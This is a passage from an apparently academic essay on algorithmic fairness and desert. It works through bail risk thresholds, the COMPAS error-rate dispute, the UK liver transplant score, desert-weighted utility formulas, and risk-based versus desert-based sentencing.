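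The choice of which individuals and groups to list matters as much as the numbers. A group's average harm cannot exceed the harm to its worst-affected member, and the machine adds the same single penalty however many groups exceed the threshold. So once every individual is on the list, adding a neighbourhood or an ethnic group changes nothing. A designer who wants to protect larger groups from small but widespread disadvantages has to leave individuals off the list or give those groups a lower threshold.

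## Fairness between groups

Public disputes about fair algorithms usually concern groups, such as races, sexes and age bands. The typical complaint is that a system makes more mistakes at one group's expense than at another's. A system that minimises expected harm can do this even if it has no information about anyone's group.

### One threshold for everyone

Suppose a judge must either detain a defendant until trial or release him. Count a violent crime as a harm of 1 and detention as a harm of c, and let p be the probability that he commits a violent crime if released. Release has an expected harm of p, and detention has a harm of c, assuming it prevents the crime. A judge who minimises expected harm will therefore detain him whenever p is above c. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) proves that this single threshold is the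 best rule if nothing else constrains the judge. Race makes no difference to c. If detention is worse for a defendant with small children, her threshold should be higher, whatever her group.

The threshold still depends on a moral judgement. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, cites estimates that releasing someone who reoffends is from 2.6 to more than 15 times as harmful as detaining someone who would not have reoffended. At 2.6 times, the judge should detain anyone whose risk is above 1/(1 + 2.6), or about 28%. At 15 times, the threshold falls to about 6%.

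Suppose there are two groups of 100 defendants each, and a score puts each person's risk of reoffending at either 60% or 20%. In group A, 75 people have the higher score, and in group B only 25 do. The score is calibrated, meaning that people with the same score reoffend at the same rate whichever group they belong to. In both groups, 60% of those with the higher score would reoffend, and 20% of those with the lower score would. The base rate, meaning the share of a group who would reoffend, is therefore 50% in A and 30% in B. With a threshold of 50%, the judge detains everyone with the higher score.

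| Per 100 defendants | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Detained, would have reoffended | 45 | 15 |
| Detained, would not have reoffended | 30 | 10 |
| Released, reoffend | 5 | 15 |
| Released, do not reoffend | 20 | 60 |
| False positive rate | 60% (30 of 50) | 14% (10 of 70) |
| False negative rate | 10% (5 of 50) | 50% (15 of 30) |

The false positive rate is the share of people the system flags as dangerous among those who would not reoffend. The false negative rate is the share it misses among those who would. The judge treats any two people with the same score alike, yet a harmless member of group A is about four times as likely to go to jail as a harmless member of group B.

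### Why the rates cannot all match

Chouldechova showed that a better choice of threshold cannot remove this kind of gap. Her proof uses the positive predictive value, or PPV, which is the share of flagged people who do reoffend. Let p now stand for a group's base rate, and FPR and FNR for its false positive and false negative rates. In a group of N people, Np reoffend, and the system correctly flags Np(1 − FNR) of them. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false ones, so the number of false flags is Np(1 − FNR)(1 − PPV)/PPV. Dividing by the N(1 − p) people who do not reoffend gives

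FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

If two groups have different base rates but the same PPV and false negative rate, their false positive rates must differ. For example, if the PPV is 0.6 and the false negative rate is 0.4 in both groups, the group with a base rate of 50% has a false positive rate of 1 × 0.667 × 0.6, or 40%. The group with a base rate of 30% has a false positive rate of 0.429 × 0.667 × 0.6, or about 17%.

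A designer who wants a 17% false positive rate in both groups has to give up something else. The designer can flag far fewer people in the first group, but if the PPV stays at 0.6, the false negative rate there must rise from 40% to 74%, so the system misses 37 of every 50 people who reoffend instead of 20. The designer can also find a better predictor for that group and raise its PPV to 0.78, but then flagged people in the two groups are no longer equally likely to reoffend.

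Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a similar result for risk scores at about the same time. If a score is calibrated, its average among people who reoffend and its average among people who do not cannot both be the same for the two groups, unless prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates.

### The COMPAS dispute

These proofs came out of an argument about COMPAS, a risk score that the company Northpointe developed for American courts. In 2016, reporters at ProPublica compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their records over the next two years. Among people who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk rating. Among those who did reoffend, black defendants were about half as likely to have a low-risk rating. ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against black defendants.

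Northpointe replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both races, meaning that the PPVs matched. Other critics showed that the scores were calibrated. In Corbett-Davies and colleagues' analysis, for example, 60% of white defendants and 61% of black defendants with a score of 7 out of 10 reoffended.

Both sides described the data correctly. Chouldechova found base rates of 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. By her formula, that difference would make the false positive rate 1.6 times as high for black defendants if the PPV and false negative rate were the same for both races. Some critics thought ProPublica had set the cutoff for "high risk" too low, but a large gap remained at the higher cutoff they preferred.

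### The price of equal rates

A designer who objects to the gap can constrain the harm minimiser. Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated how three such constraints would affect violent crime by released defendants, compared with a single threshold. They used records of 3,377 defendants from Broward County, trained a new risk model that did not use race, and set each rule to detain 30% of defendants.

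| Constraint | Rise in violent crime | Detainees whom a single threshold would release |
|---|---|---|
| Detain the same share of each race | 9% | 17% |
| Give each race the same false positive rate | 7% | 14% |
| Detain the same share of each race among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 4% | 10% |

The best way to meet the first two constraints is to set a different threshold for each race, such as detaining white defendants who score above 4 and black defendants who score above 6. This raises crime because the court releases some riskier people and detains the same number of safer people instead. Without a constraint, the single threshold detained 40% of black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among people who did not later commit a violent crime, it detained 32% of black defendants and 14% of white defendants.

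The percentages apply to one county and depend on arrest records. If police arrest black residents more readily for the same conduct, the model overestimates their risk, and a constraint could do less harm than estimated. Corbett-Davies and colleagues also leave out long-term effects. They point out that a county could offer released defendants social services or replace detention with supervision, and either policy might do more good than changing the threshold. Still, a 7% rise in violent crime means more victims, who also have claims.

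The first constraint, known as statistical parity, is easier to defend in hiring than in bail. American employment law has a related test, the four-fifths rule. If an employer selects a protected group at less than 80% of the rate for the most favoured group, that is evidence of discrimination. Chouldechova thinks parity is hard to justify for predictions of crime, where it would require a court to ignore real differences in risk.

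### Does the trade-off persist in practice?

The proofs rule out perfect equality on every measure, but they do not show how large the remaining gaps must be. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, give a formula for the total. It applies to yes-or-no outcomes and to scores that are correct on average across the whole population. For such scores,

miscalibration + imbalance = MSE × [P(A | reoffends) − P(A | does not reoffend)].

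Miscalibration is a weighted average of the differences between the groups' rates of reoffending at the same score. Imbalance is a weighted average of the differences between their scores among people with the same outcome. MSE, the mean squared error, measures inaccuracy as the average squared gap between scores and outcomes. The bracket is group A's share of reoffenders minus its share of everyone else. In the example with scores of 60% and 20%, the MSE is 0.20 and the bracket is 0.625 − 0.417, so miscalibration and imbalance total about 0.042. All of this is imbalance, because the score is calibrated.

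Total unfairness falls as a model becomes more accurate, so a fairness adjustment that leaves accuracy unchanged can only move unfairness from one kind to the other, and one that reduces accuracy increases the total. When Elzayn and Goldin applied standard fairness software to the COMPAS data, methods that improved one measure tended to worsen another and raise the total. However, gaps in opposite directions cancel in the formula, so the total can be small even when both gaps are large.

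Several other recent papers suggest that designers can often come close to satisfying several criteria at once. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites experiments on 18 real-world datasets in which many models were approximately fair by several incompatible measures, once the researchers accepted small gaps. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) also finds that approximate fairness is possible, but that it requires greater sacrifices as the difference in base rates grows. It also proves that no finite checklist of criteria can certify a model as fair.

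Better data can improve both accuracy and fairness. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (2026), a study of property tax assessments, cites projects that did this by collecting more information or by correcting for bias in the data they had. But a correction can also make a system look fairer than it is. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) describes a hiring study by Sariola and colleagues, who resampled the data so that both groups had the same base rate. The groups then appeared equal on the usual measures, but the researchers still found a disparity of about 10 percentage points when they checked against data from audit studies, which test employers directly for discrimination.

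The conflict is permanent, but it is small when predictions are accurate and groups have similar base rates. Pretrial risk scores meet neither condition well, which is why the conflict is larger in the Broward County data than in many other datasets.

### Are unequal error rates unfair?

A designer should accept more expected harm to equalise error rates only if unequal rates are unfair or are a sign of something unfair. In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, the philosopher Brian Hedden (2021) argued that most statistical fairness criteria are not requirements of fairness. In his example, people in two rooms each hold a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads. A predictor reads the labels and predicts heads whenever the chance is above a half.

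Suppose, as with groups A and B, that 75 people in room A and 25 in room B hold coins with a 60% chance of heads, while everyone else's coin has a 20% chance. On average, the predictor will wrongly predict heads for 60% of the coins that land tails in room A and 14% of those in room B. Yet it has used the only relevant fact about each coin and ignored the rooms, so the people in room A seem to have no grounds for complaint. Of the criteria Hedden considers, only calibration within groups remains a possible requirement of fairness.

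Corbett-Davies and colleagues also argue that error rates are poor evidence of whether a court holds two groups to the same standard. An error rate is an average over everyone on one side of the threshold, so it depends on how far above or below the threshold they are. Two groups can therefore have different error rates under identical thresholds, even if their base rates are the same.

Defenders of equal error rates compare people who have the same outcome, rather than people with the same score, as calibration does. Elzayn and Goldin describe the principle behind this comparison as horizontal equity, meaning that people who are alike in the relevant respect should receive the same treatment. Two defendants who would both stay out of trouble are alike in the respect that matters most to a bail court, and seem to have equal claims to release. The judge would release them both if she knew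 how they would behave, but she doesn't know this when she decides.

In *People Are Not Coins*, Viganò and colleagues (2022) reply to Hedden that his predictor knows each coin's chance of landing heads, whereas a risk score infers a person's chances from the records of similar people. People choose which records to collect and which similarities to count. A group can suffer more errors because those choices represent its members poorly, and Hedden's coin example does not include this source of error.

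Calibration is also too weak to guarantee fairness. Corbett-Davies and colleagues imagine an official who wants to release every white defendant. In his county, 20% of black and 20% of white defendants reoffend, and he detains anyone with a risk score above 30%. He uses prior arrests to give black defendants scores of 10%, 20% or 40%, but gives every white defendant a score of 20%. His scores are calibrated and his threshold is the same for everyone, yet he detains only black defendants. Comparing false positive rates would reveal the bias, because the rate for white defendants would be zero.

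The burdens of false positives also add up across a group. Suppose a high-risk rating adds ten months to a sentence. Chouldechova's analysis implies that the average difference in punishment between harmless members of two groups is the extra penalty multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. If the rates are 60% for group A and 14% for group B, harmless members of group A would serve about four and a half months more on average.

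Hedden's example is a convincing objection to the view that unequal error rates are unfair in themselves. But the predictor in his example knows everyone's true chances, which no court does. For a real court, a large gap in error rates is a good reason to check whether the data are worse for one group, whether the recorded outcome reflects biased policing, and whether the penalty for a false alarm is too harsh. Zhang, Ying and Miao (2026), in *Identifying the desert decision rule to assess and achieve fairness*, respond to biased records by treating the decision each person deserved as a hidden variable to estimate.

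Public opinion doesn't resolve the dispute. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,193 people, one about hiring and one about bail. Participants of every political leaning, race and gender liked algorithms that ignored group membership and condemned those that favoured privileged groups. They disagreed about algorithms that favoured historically marginalised groups. In the bail experiment, members of racial minorities rated these as highly as group-blind algorithms, while members of the racial majority rated them as badly as algorithms that favoured privileged groups. Telling participants that the system was unjust did not change their views. Lima and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which people preferred bail algorithms with equal false positive rates.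 Many people may therefore want both group-blind treatment and equal error rates, but a court usually cannot provide both when base rates differ.

### The British liver score

A score can also disadvantage a group because it predicts the wrong thing. Since March 2018, the United Kingdom has used the Transplant Benefit Score to offer many donated livers to adults on a national waiting list. Before then, livers went to transplant centres by region, and each centre chose patients by estimated need (Allen, Taylor and colleagues, *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*).

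The British Liver Trust, a patient charity, explains that the designers considered three goals. Ranking by need puts the sickest patients first, and ranking by utility favours those who would live longest after a transplant. Ranking by benefit, which the designers chose, combines the two by measuring how much longer a patient would live with the transplant than without it. The score uses 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor, according to *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?*, and the patient with the highest score for a particular liver gets the first offer.

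This is close to minimising expected harm, except that the score counts survival only over the next five years. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues explain in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* how this limit disadvantages younger patients. Most patients of any age survive for five years after a transplant, so each can expect about 4.5 of those years. Younger patients are also more likely to survive for five years without one. Suppose that without a transplant a 30-year-old would live for four of the next five years and a 60-year-old for two. The score then credits the transplant with half a year for the younger patient and two and a half years for the older one. If the transplant would in fact add 30 years to the younger patient's life and 12 to the older one's, a score that counted whole lifetimes would rank the younger patient first.

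The designers chose five years because they lacked data on longer periods. A patient group had warned them in 2015 that the limit would understate the benefit to younger people. In 2023 the Financial Times reported the case of Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old patient who discovered the score by accident and found she could not appeal against it. A liver specialist told the newspaper that nobody under 45 could score high enough for priority, however ill they were.

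A 2024 study in *The Lancet Healthy Longevity* supports a somewhat weaker claim. As quoted by seven patient groups in PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), the study reports that predicted benefit was greater for older patients, even some not ill enough to join the list, than for many younger patients with severe disease. The BBC's *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants* reported that younger patients waited 156 days longer on average than those over 60. Social Care Today's *Liver transplant waiting list limbo enforced on young people* reported that the gap had been about 40 days before the new scheme.

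NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs the scheme, replies that the scheme saves lives. In a simulation described in *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate*, ranking by benefit reduced deaths on the waiting list and maximised patients' total years of life. Results since the change are less clear. In NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, 10% to 11% of patients who joined the list before the change died or became too ill for a transplant within a year. Since the change, the figure has varied by year from 6% to 12%. One-year survival after a transplant has not changed significantly.

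The defence also has to answer the objection that the score fails to achieve its own aim. Narayanan and colleagues argue that the score mostly measures need, because predicted survival after a transplant is nearly the same for everybody. If so, a better measure of need would be expected to reduce deaths on the waiting list, and that reduction would not show that the livers produce the most years of life. They suggest collecting longer-term data or adding a constraint on the ages of the patients who receive livers. They are less keen on removing age from the formula, since the main fault is in what the score predicts.

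Extending the time limit would correct the measurement, but it would move the disadvantage to older patients, who have fewer years to gain. Younger patients could argue that they have not yet had a fair share of life, while older patients could reply that they need a liver just as badly. Counting all the life-years gained doesn't determine which claim is stronger.

The scheme was still running in late 2025. Its statisticians had updated the score in 2022, after finding that patients with liver cancer rarely received offers, and in 2023 they stopped counting whether a patient was in hospital. A formal review then recommended larger changes. PSC Support is a charity for people with a chronic liver disease that often begins in early adulthood. According to its response, *NLOS*, the review's draft recommended an appeals process, an end to the use of age as an unadjusted factor, and a score based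 on need that would include quality of life. An NHS Blood and Transplant paper from the same year says staff were still working on changes arising from the review. The national score does not cover livers from donors whose hearts have stopped, and hospitals continue to choose who receives them. PSC Support wants to keep that arrangement until a new scheme proves fair, because it lets doctors help patients who miss out under the national score.

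## Desert

Claims of desert usually depend on conduct, whereas a patient can have a claim to a kidney whatever she has done. In the analysis that the philosopher Joel Feinberg made standard in 1970, a desert claim involves a person, a treatment, and a basis, which is the fact about the person that makes the treatment fitting. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desert* gives the formula "S deserves M in virtue of B". For example, a motorcyclist (S) deserves to be spared (M) because she took the trouble to wear a helmet (B). *Desert is a dyadic relation* argues that the basis explains the relation rather than being part of it, but a program would need all three items on either view.

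What makes a person deserving depends on the treatment in question. A student who writes a good essay deserves a high grade but not a shorter wait for surgery, and wearing a helmet may be relevant to whom a self-driving car should hit but not to who should get a loan. Giving each person a single desert score for every system to use would therefore be a mistake.

People also disagree about what makes someone deserve a particular treatment. The philosopher Michael Boylan imagines two puzzle makers. One receives a puzzle already 80% complete and finishes it, while the other starts from nothing and completes 80%. A rule that rewards finishing favours the one who did a fifth of the work. The same records are enough to apply either this rule or one that rewards the amount of work done, but they do not show which rule is right.

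### Entitlement, need and incentive

Suppose the leader of a car race hits debris and crashes just before the finish. The next driver across the line is entitled to the prize, but many people would say the leader deserved it. Entitlement comes from an institution's rules, so a program can often establish it by applying them. Desert can exist without any rule, and people can appeal to it when criticising existing rules.

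Desert differs from need, since a sick child has a claim to care however she has behaved. Some philosophers would say that she deserves the care, but distinguishing the two ideas is useful because they can favour different people. Desert also differs from liability, since a person can lose the right not to be harmed without deserving the harm.

The philosopher Henry Sidgwick described a "utilitarian interpretation" on which a person deserves a reward if rewarding them would encourage similar services. If that were all desert meant, a harm minimiser that considers long-term effects would already account for desert. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desert* gives several counterexamples to this interpretation. Granting a hostage-taker's demand for half an hour of television time may be the best way to save lives, but he does not deserve it. Hanging an innocent man whom everyone believes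 guilty might deter a wave of cruel crimes, even though he does not deserve to be punished.

### Comparative and non-comparative desert

Non-comparative desert sets a level of treatment for each person separately, while comparative desert concerns how people fare relative to one another. Malcai and Segev (2024), in *The Imperialism of Desert*, describe two people who do the same job with equal effort per hour, one for 100 hours a month and the other for 200. If they deserve $2,000 and $4,000 but their employer pays them $1,000 and $2,000, the pay satisfies comparative desert but violates non-comparative desert.

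Rendall holds that all desert claims about distribution are comparative. But a machine that followed only comparative desert, like one that followed only fairness in Broome's sense, would ignore how well off people are in absolute terms. Malcai and Segev point out that it would be indifferent to whether two good people both suffered or both flourished, as long as the gap between them matched the difference in their conduct.

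### The argument from luck

John Rawls gave the best-known argument against desert in 1971. He held that nobody deserves their natural talents or the family they were born into, and that these strongly influence even the character that enables a person to make an effort. If people can deserve something only on a basis that they also deserve, they seem to deserve little or nothing. The careful motorcyclist, for example, may be careful because his parents were. Interpreters disagree about how far Rawls meant to take the argument. Scepticism about desert is nevertheless widespread, and Wu, in a thesis on the subject, calls it the dominant view.

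Robert Nozick replied that a basis for desert need not itself be deserved. A pianist can deserve applause for years of practice even though she did nothing to deserve her hands. People can also deserve something without being responsible for the basis at all. If a negligent restaurant poisons its customers, they deserve compensation, though they did not bring the illness on themselves.

Compensation is an easy case, however, because nobody suffers for their bad luck. A machine that directs harm towards careless people makes them suffer, and a careless upbringing seems a better excuse in that case. Nozick's reply is more useful because it challenges the assumption that whatever makes someone deserving must itself be deserved, though it leaves open how much of anyone's conduct is their own doing.

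Even people who believe in desert face a practical question, raised by Miller (1998) in *Desert and merit*, about how we can know what people deserve when we cannot see inside their heads. David Hume had already objected that people are poor judges of merit, especially their own. One response is to judge desert only in small settings, such as a classroom, where the judge knows the people involved. Automated systems, by contrast, usually have only a few facts about each of many strangers.

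### Weighting harm by desert

Feldman (1997), in *Adjusting utility for justice*, offers a way to include desert when adding up utility. He imagines cruel Haves, who have always lived well on goods stolen from kind, long-suffering Have Nots. Someone can now give extra goods to either group, and the goods would bring either group the same pleasure. The unadjusted total would be the same either way, although the Have Nots clearly deserve the goods more.

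Feldman's solution is to make the value of each pleasure or pain depend on how far the recipient deserves it. Pleasure is more valuable and pain is worse when the person deserves good things, and both count for less when the person deserves bad things.

Suppose a machine multiplies harm to Nora, who deserves good treatment, by 1.5 and harm to Victor, who deserves bad treatment, by 0.5. It must impose either 8 units of harm on Nora or 10 on Victor. Harming Nora would minimise unweighted harm, but the weighted harms are 8 × 1.5 = 12 for Nora and 10 × 0.5 = 5 for Victor, so the machine harms Victor. It would still choose Victor if the harm to him were anything below 24 units, which is three times the harm Nora would otherwise suffer.

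The weights do not depend on how much harm Victor deserves. Even if he deserves only a small fine, his tenth unit of harm still counts at half weight. Vallentyne (1995), in *Taking Justice Too Seriously*, considers dropping the assumption that each further unit is equally deserved, which would allow the weight to change as the harm grows.

### Merit and fit

Persson (1997), in *Ambiguities in Feldman's Desert-adjusted Values*, argues that Feldman's proposal can be read in three ways. On the merit reading, wellbeing counts for more when it goes to a more deserving person, as it does with the weights. On the fit reading, value depends on how close people come to getting what they deserve. The third reading combines the two.

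In *Desert as Fit*, Arrhenius shows that Feldman switches between merit and fit. Feldman's rules imply that one unit of pleasure is worth more than usual if it goes to someone who deserves 100 units. Yet he assigns a value of −49 to the life of a person who deserves 100 units and receives only one, because she gets so much less than she deserves.

The two readings can recommend opposite actions. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Smith deserves a wellbeing of 10 and has 0, while Jones deserves 20 and already has 100. Someone can give either of them 10 more units. If we multiply wellbeing by the level deserved, helping Jones adds 200 and helping Smith adds only 100. A simple fit formula gives the sensible answer:

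value = wellbeing − |wellbeing − deserved wellbeing|.

The vertical bars mean the size of the gap, whether it is positive or negative. Under this formula, helping Smith adds 20 and helping Jones adds nothing.

Suppose Nora and Victor both start at 0, and Nora deserves 10 while Victor deserves −5. Under the formula, every unit of harm to Nora counts double. The first five units of harm to Victor count for nothing, because they bring him down to the level he deserves, but every later unit counts double.

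| Rule | 8 units to Nora | 10 units to Victor | Harm to Victor that equals 8 to Nora |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain total | 8 | 10 | 8 |
| Weights of 1.5 and 0.5 | 12 | 5 | 24 |
| Fit formula | 16 | 10 | 13 |

The fit formula protects Victor better against excessive harm, but it makes the machine indifferent between leaving him alone and harming him by five units when the harm helps nobody. Arrhenius (2003), in *Feldman's Desert-Adjusted Utilitarianism and Population Ethics*, notes that Feldman considers treating some deserved pain as good. A machine built on that idea would have a reason to seek Victor out and harm him. To avoid this, a designer needs a separate constraint that forbids harming anyone unless it spares somebody else.

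Malcai and Segev discuss whether deserved harm should count against an action at all, which is the philosophical question behind this choice. When a court justly punishes a murderer, people who believe in retribution do not usually regard his suffering as a reason against punishing him that justice outweighs. But it is hard to accept that desert cancels every other moral consideration. Malcai and Segev find powerful arguments on both sides.

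### Sharing between people

In *Consequentialism, Distribution and Desert*, Carlson (1997) proposes two requirements for any theory of this kind. If there is exactly enough wellbeing to give everyone what they deserve, doing so should be best. If everyone deserves the same, an equal distribution should be best. Carlson argues that Feldman's theory violates both requirements and that Vallentyne's has similar flaws.

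Constant weights fail these tests too. If Nora deserves 20 units, Victor deserves 10 and there are 30 to share, a machine that weights Nora's wellbeing more heavily will give her all 30. Malcai and Segev make the related objection that even a slight difference in desert would give everything to the more deserving person. Similarly, a machine that weights harm to two people at 1.01 and 1, and must assign a hundred equal burdens one at a time, will put all of them on the slightly less deserving person.

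Carlson's alternative raises each shortfall to a power, so that large shortfalls count disproportionately. A person who deserves d and receives a smaller amount p contributes d − (d − p)^m to the value of the outcome, where m is greater than 1. Persson objects that no value of m works well. If m is 2, someone who receives 6 of the 10 units she deserves contributes 10 − 16 = −6, as if her fairly good life made the world worse. If m is close to 1, giving 10 units to one of two equally deserving people is almost as good as giving them 5 each.

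Arrhenius also objects that Carlson's formula makes giving one unit to a person who has 1 of the 2 she deserves as valuable as giving it to a person who has 99 of 100. He prefers to add the value of fit to wellbeing as a separate term, with larger gains from closing larger gaps, and proves that this meets both of Carlson's requirements.

One such term is a penalty equal to the square of the gap between what a person has and what she deserves. Dividing that penalty by the amount she deserves would also answer Arrhenius's objection. With a fixed total to share, the best distribution would then give everyone the same fraction of what they deserve, just as Romeo repays each of his creditors half of what he owes them. But the divided penalty is undefined for someone who deserves zero.

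More broadly, Persson objects that none of the three readings captures comparisons between people. Suppose two employees each deserve a bonus of 10, and one has already received 6, which nobody can change. If the machine adds up a separate value for each person, the best bonus for the other employee is still 10. Under comparative desert, 6 is better, or there is at least something wrong with 10. A designer can account for this only by adding a term that depends on both people at once.

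*The Right, the Good and the Problem of Distinct Identities* raises a different objection, that Feldman's theory collapses into a deontological one, in which justice limits the pursuit of good outcomes. One reason it gives is that the theory lets justice take absolute priority. Finite weights don't allow this, since the machine will harm Nora if the alternative is a harm to Victor above 24. The paper also argues that the supposed value of justice is entirely derivative. This is harder to answer, because the weights only record a judgement about what people deserve. A designer can still use them, but must justify that judgement separately.

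### Kagan's graphs

These formulas are only outlines and leave many choices open. Skow (2012), in *How to adjust utility for desert*, complains of an "embarrassment of riches" because too many formulas fit the same general ideas about desert. Feldman calls his own numbers "somewhat arbitrary".

In *The Geometry of Desert* (2012), the philosopher Shelly Kagan graphs the choices. The horizontal axis shows a person's wellbeing, and the height of the curve shows how good that level is from the standpoint of desert alone. Each curve is a mountain that peaks at the wellbeing the person deserves. For someone who deserves well, the side for getting too little is steeper, so a shortfall is worse than an equal excess. For someone who deserves ill, the other side is steeper, so too much suffering is less bad than too little. Kagan intends desert to be combined with other values, and a court that would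 rather punish too lightly than too harshly would have to add them before using that part of the graph.

Kagan's account also includes comparative desert. If one person has more than he deserves and nobody can change this, it is satisfied when the other person is the same vertical distance below her own peak. If she is more deserving, her slope on that side is gentler, so she must receive a larger excess to be that far below her peak.

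The graphs are more flexible than a pair of weights, but a designer must specify more. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Geometry of Desert* discusses where the baseline lies, how steep the slopes are, and whether they curve. Slopes that flatten towards the peak favour proportional sharing, but straight slopes do not necessarily do so.

### Learning desert from data

Perhaps a machine could use past decisions, even biased ones, to learn what people deserve. Zhang and colleagues treat the decision a person deserved, given her actions, efforts or abilities, as a hidden variable and estimate it. They train the machine to predict this decision instead of the one she received.

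They make three main assumptions:

- Among people with the same relevant characteristics, the deserved decision does not depend on group membership.
- Bias runs one way. Nobody in the disadvantaged group gets a favourable decision they don't deserve, and nobody in the advantaged group is refused one they do deserve.
- Some recorded fact helps to predict the deserved decision but does not affect how the bias operates.

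Suppose an employer calls back 30% of strong applicants and 15% of weak ones in the disadvantaged group, and 46% of strong applicants and 28% of weak ones in the advantaged group. Within the disadvantaged group, bias removes the same fraction of deserved callbacks from strong and weak applicants, so strong applicants must deserve callbacks twice as often as weak ones.

In the advantaged group, bias removes the same fraction of deserved rejections for strong and weak applicants. Their actual rejection rates are 54% and 72%, so their deserved rejection rates must also be in the ratio 3 to 4. The only deserved callback rates that satisfy both conditions are 40% for strong applicants and 20% for weak ones. The employer therefore turned away a quarter of the deserving applicants in the disadvantaged group and called back a tenth of the undeserving applicants in the advantaged group.

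Zhang and colleagues apply the method to an experiment that Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan published in 2004. The experimenters sent employers 4,870 invented résumés with randomly assigned names. Employers called back 9.65% of the résumés with white-sounding names and 6.45% of those with black-sounding names. The experimenters had also rated each résumé's quality, which employers could not see directly, so Zhang and colleagues use this rating as the fact that predicts desert but not bias.

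They estimate that 1.61% of the decisions differed from the deserved ones, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.85% to 2.36%. This estimate depends little on the theory of desert. With randomly assigned names and two groups of equal size, the method's equations make it half the gap in callback rates. The gap was 3.20 percentage points, and half of that is 1.60.

The model attributes most of the unfairness to discrimination against black-sounding names, and little to undeserved preference for white-sounding ones. For a cluster of roughly 100 to 200 résumés, nearly all for sales jobs, it estimates that an applicant with a black-sounding name who deserved a callback would be refused one about 60% of the time. A callback rule based on this model also selects different applicants. Of those with black-sounding names whom it would call back, a model trained to copy the employers rejects 65%, and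 one that merely ignores race rejects 34%.

In simulations, where the deserved decision is known, the method ranks a deserving person above an undeserving one about 82% of the time, compared with 60% for a model that copies past decisions. The method becomes less reliable when its assumptions fail. If each group also has a 10% rate of the errors that the second assumption rules out, the 95% confidence intervals contain the true level of unfairness only about 84% of the time.

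### Where the basis comes from

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a coin flip would satisfy their first assumption, the main fairness condition. The flip ignores race, but winning it doesn't make someone deserve a job. The third assumption requires résumé quality to predict the deserved decision, which rules out an ordinary coin but not necessarily one weighted towards better résumés. What makes someone deserve a job therefore has to be specified separately from the statistical assumptions.

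In practice, the method takes much of its standard of desert from the employers. If they reject applicants with career gaps more often than others, and at the same rate whatever the name on the résumé, the method treats those rejections as deserved, even though some applicants may have taken the time off to care for a dying parent. It can detect a bias only if that bias affects the groups differently.

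The number of vacancies also affects the result. Under the model's assumptions, the average deserved callback rate must lie between the two groups' rates, 6.45% and 9.65%, which implies that more than nine in ten applicants did not deserve a callback. Many of them may have been well qualified but applied to employers with few interviews to offer. The hidden variable is therefore better described as "would have received a callback from an employer without racial bias" than as "deserved a callback".

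Zhang and colleagues also allow the deserved decision to favour a disadvantaged group, but the decision-maker must set the size of that preference in advance. They argue that aiming at the deserved decision avoids the usual trade-off between accuracy and fairness. This approach does avoid the conflict with past decisions, but if the share of deserving people differs between groups, the impossibility results about error rates also apply to deserved decisions.

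### Effort and circumstance

In the 1990s, the economist John Roemer proposed sorting people into types by circumstances they cannot control, such as their parents' education, and measuring effort by a person's rank within their type. Equal opportunity, on his account, means that people with the same rank should do equally well whatever their type.

Suppose test scores are spread evenly between 50 and 90 at well-funded schools and between 30 and 70 at poor ones. A student from a poor school who scores 66 has done better than 90% of students at poor schools, while a student from a well-funded school who scores 70 has done better than only half of students at well-funded ones. Roemer's method ranks her above him and treats her 66 as equivalent to an 86 at his school. A hidden-variable model will favour him if its designer counts the raw score as a relevant characteristic and the school as irrelevant.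 The methods differ in whether they count the effect of a poor school as part of the student's desert.

In 2019 Hoda Heidari and three co-authors applied this framework to fairness criteria in machine learning. They showed that several standard criteria can be read as versions of equality of opportunity that make different assumptions about what people are responsible for. A designer who chooses one of these criteria therefore also takes a position on desert, perhaps without noticing.

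Roemer's method answers part of the argument from luck, because nobody loses credit for belonging to a type with low scores. But it counts every difference within a type as effort, including differences in talent or health that are missing from the records. Adding those circumstances makes the types smaller and leaves less variation to attribute to effort. With enough detail, each student would be the only member of a type and there would be no ranks to compare, which is close to Rawls's conclusion. Someone has to decide which circumstances to leave out before the types become that small.

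## Desert and prediction in punishment and medicine

Desert depends on what a person has done, but a procedure that minimises expected harm uses the person's past only as evidence about what may happen.

Suppose Leo and Sam commit a burglary as equal partners, and a court convicts them both. A risk score puts Leo's chance of committing a serious crime in the next year at 60% and Sam's at 15%. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that each man's risk falls by a quarter every year, that he commits no crimes in prison, and that a year in prison does a fifth as much harm as a serious crime.

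A court that minimises expected harm will hold each man as long as his yearly risk is above 20%. It releases Sam immediately. Leo's risk is 60% in the first year, then 45%, 34% and 25%, and drops to 19% in the fifth, so the court holds him for four years.

Leo and Sam deserve the same punishment, because they did the same thing for the same reasons. If the burglary deserves two years in prison, each man should get two years. By the minimiser's count, this adds expected harm equal to about a third of a serious crime. Of this, 0.19 comes from Leo being free for two years while he is still dangerous, and 0.14 comes from Sam spending two years in prison for too little benefit.

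The conviction itself plays no part in the minimiser's calculation. If Leo's neighbour has never broken the law but also has a 60% risk, the minimiser would also imprison him for four years.

### Youth raises risk and lowers blame

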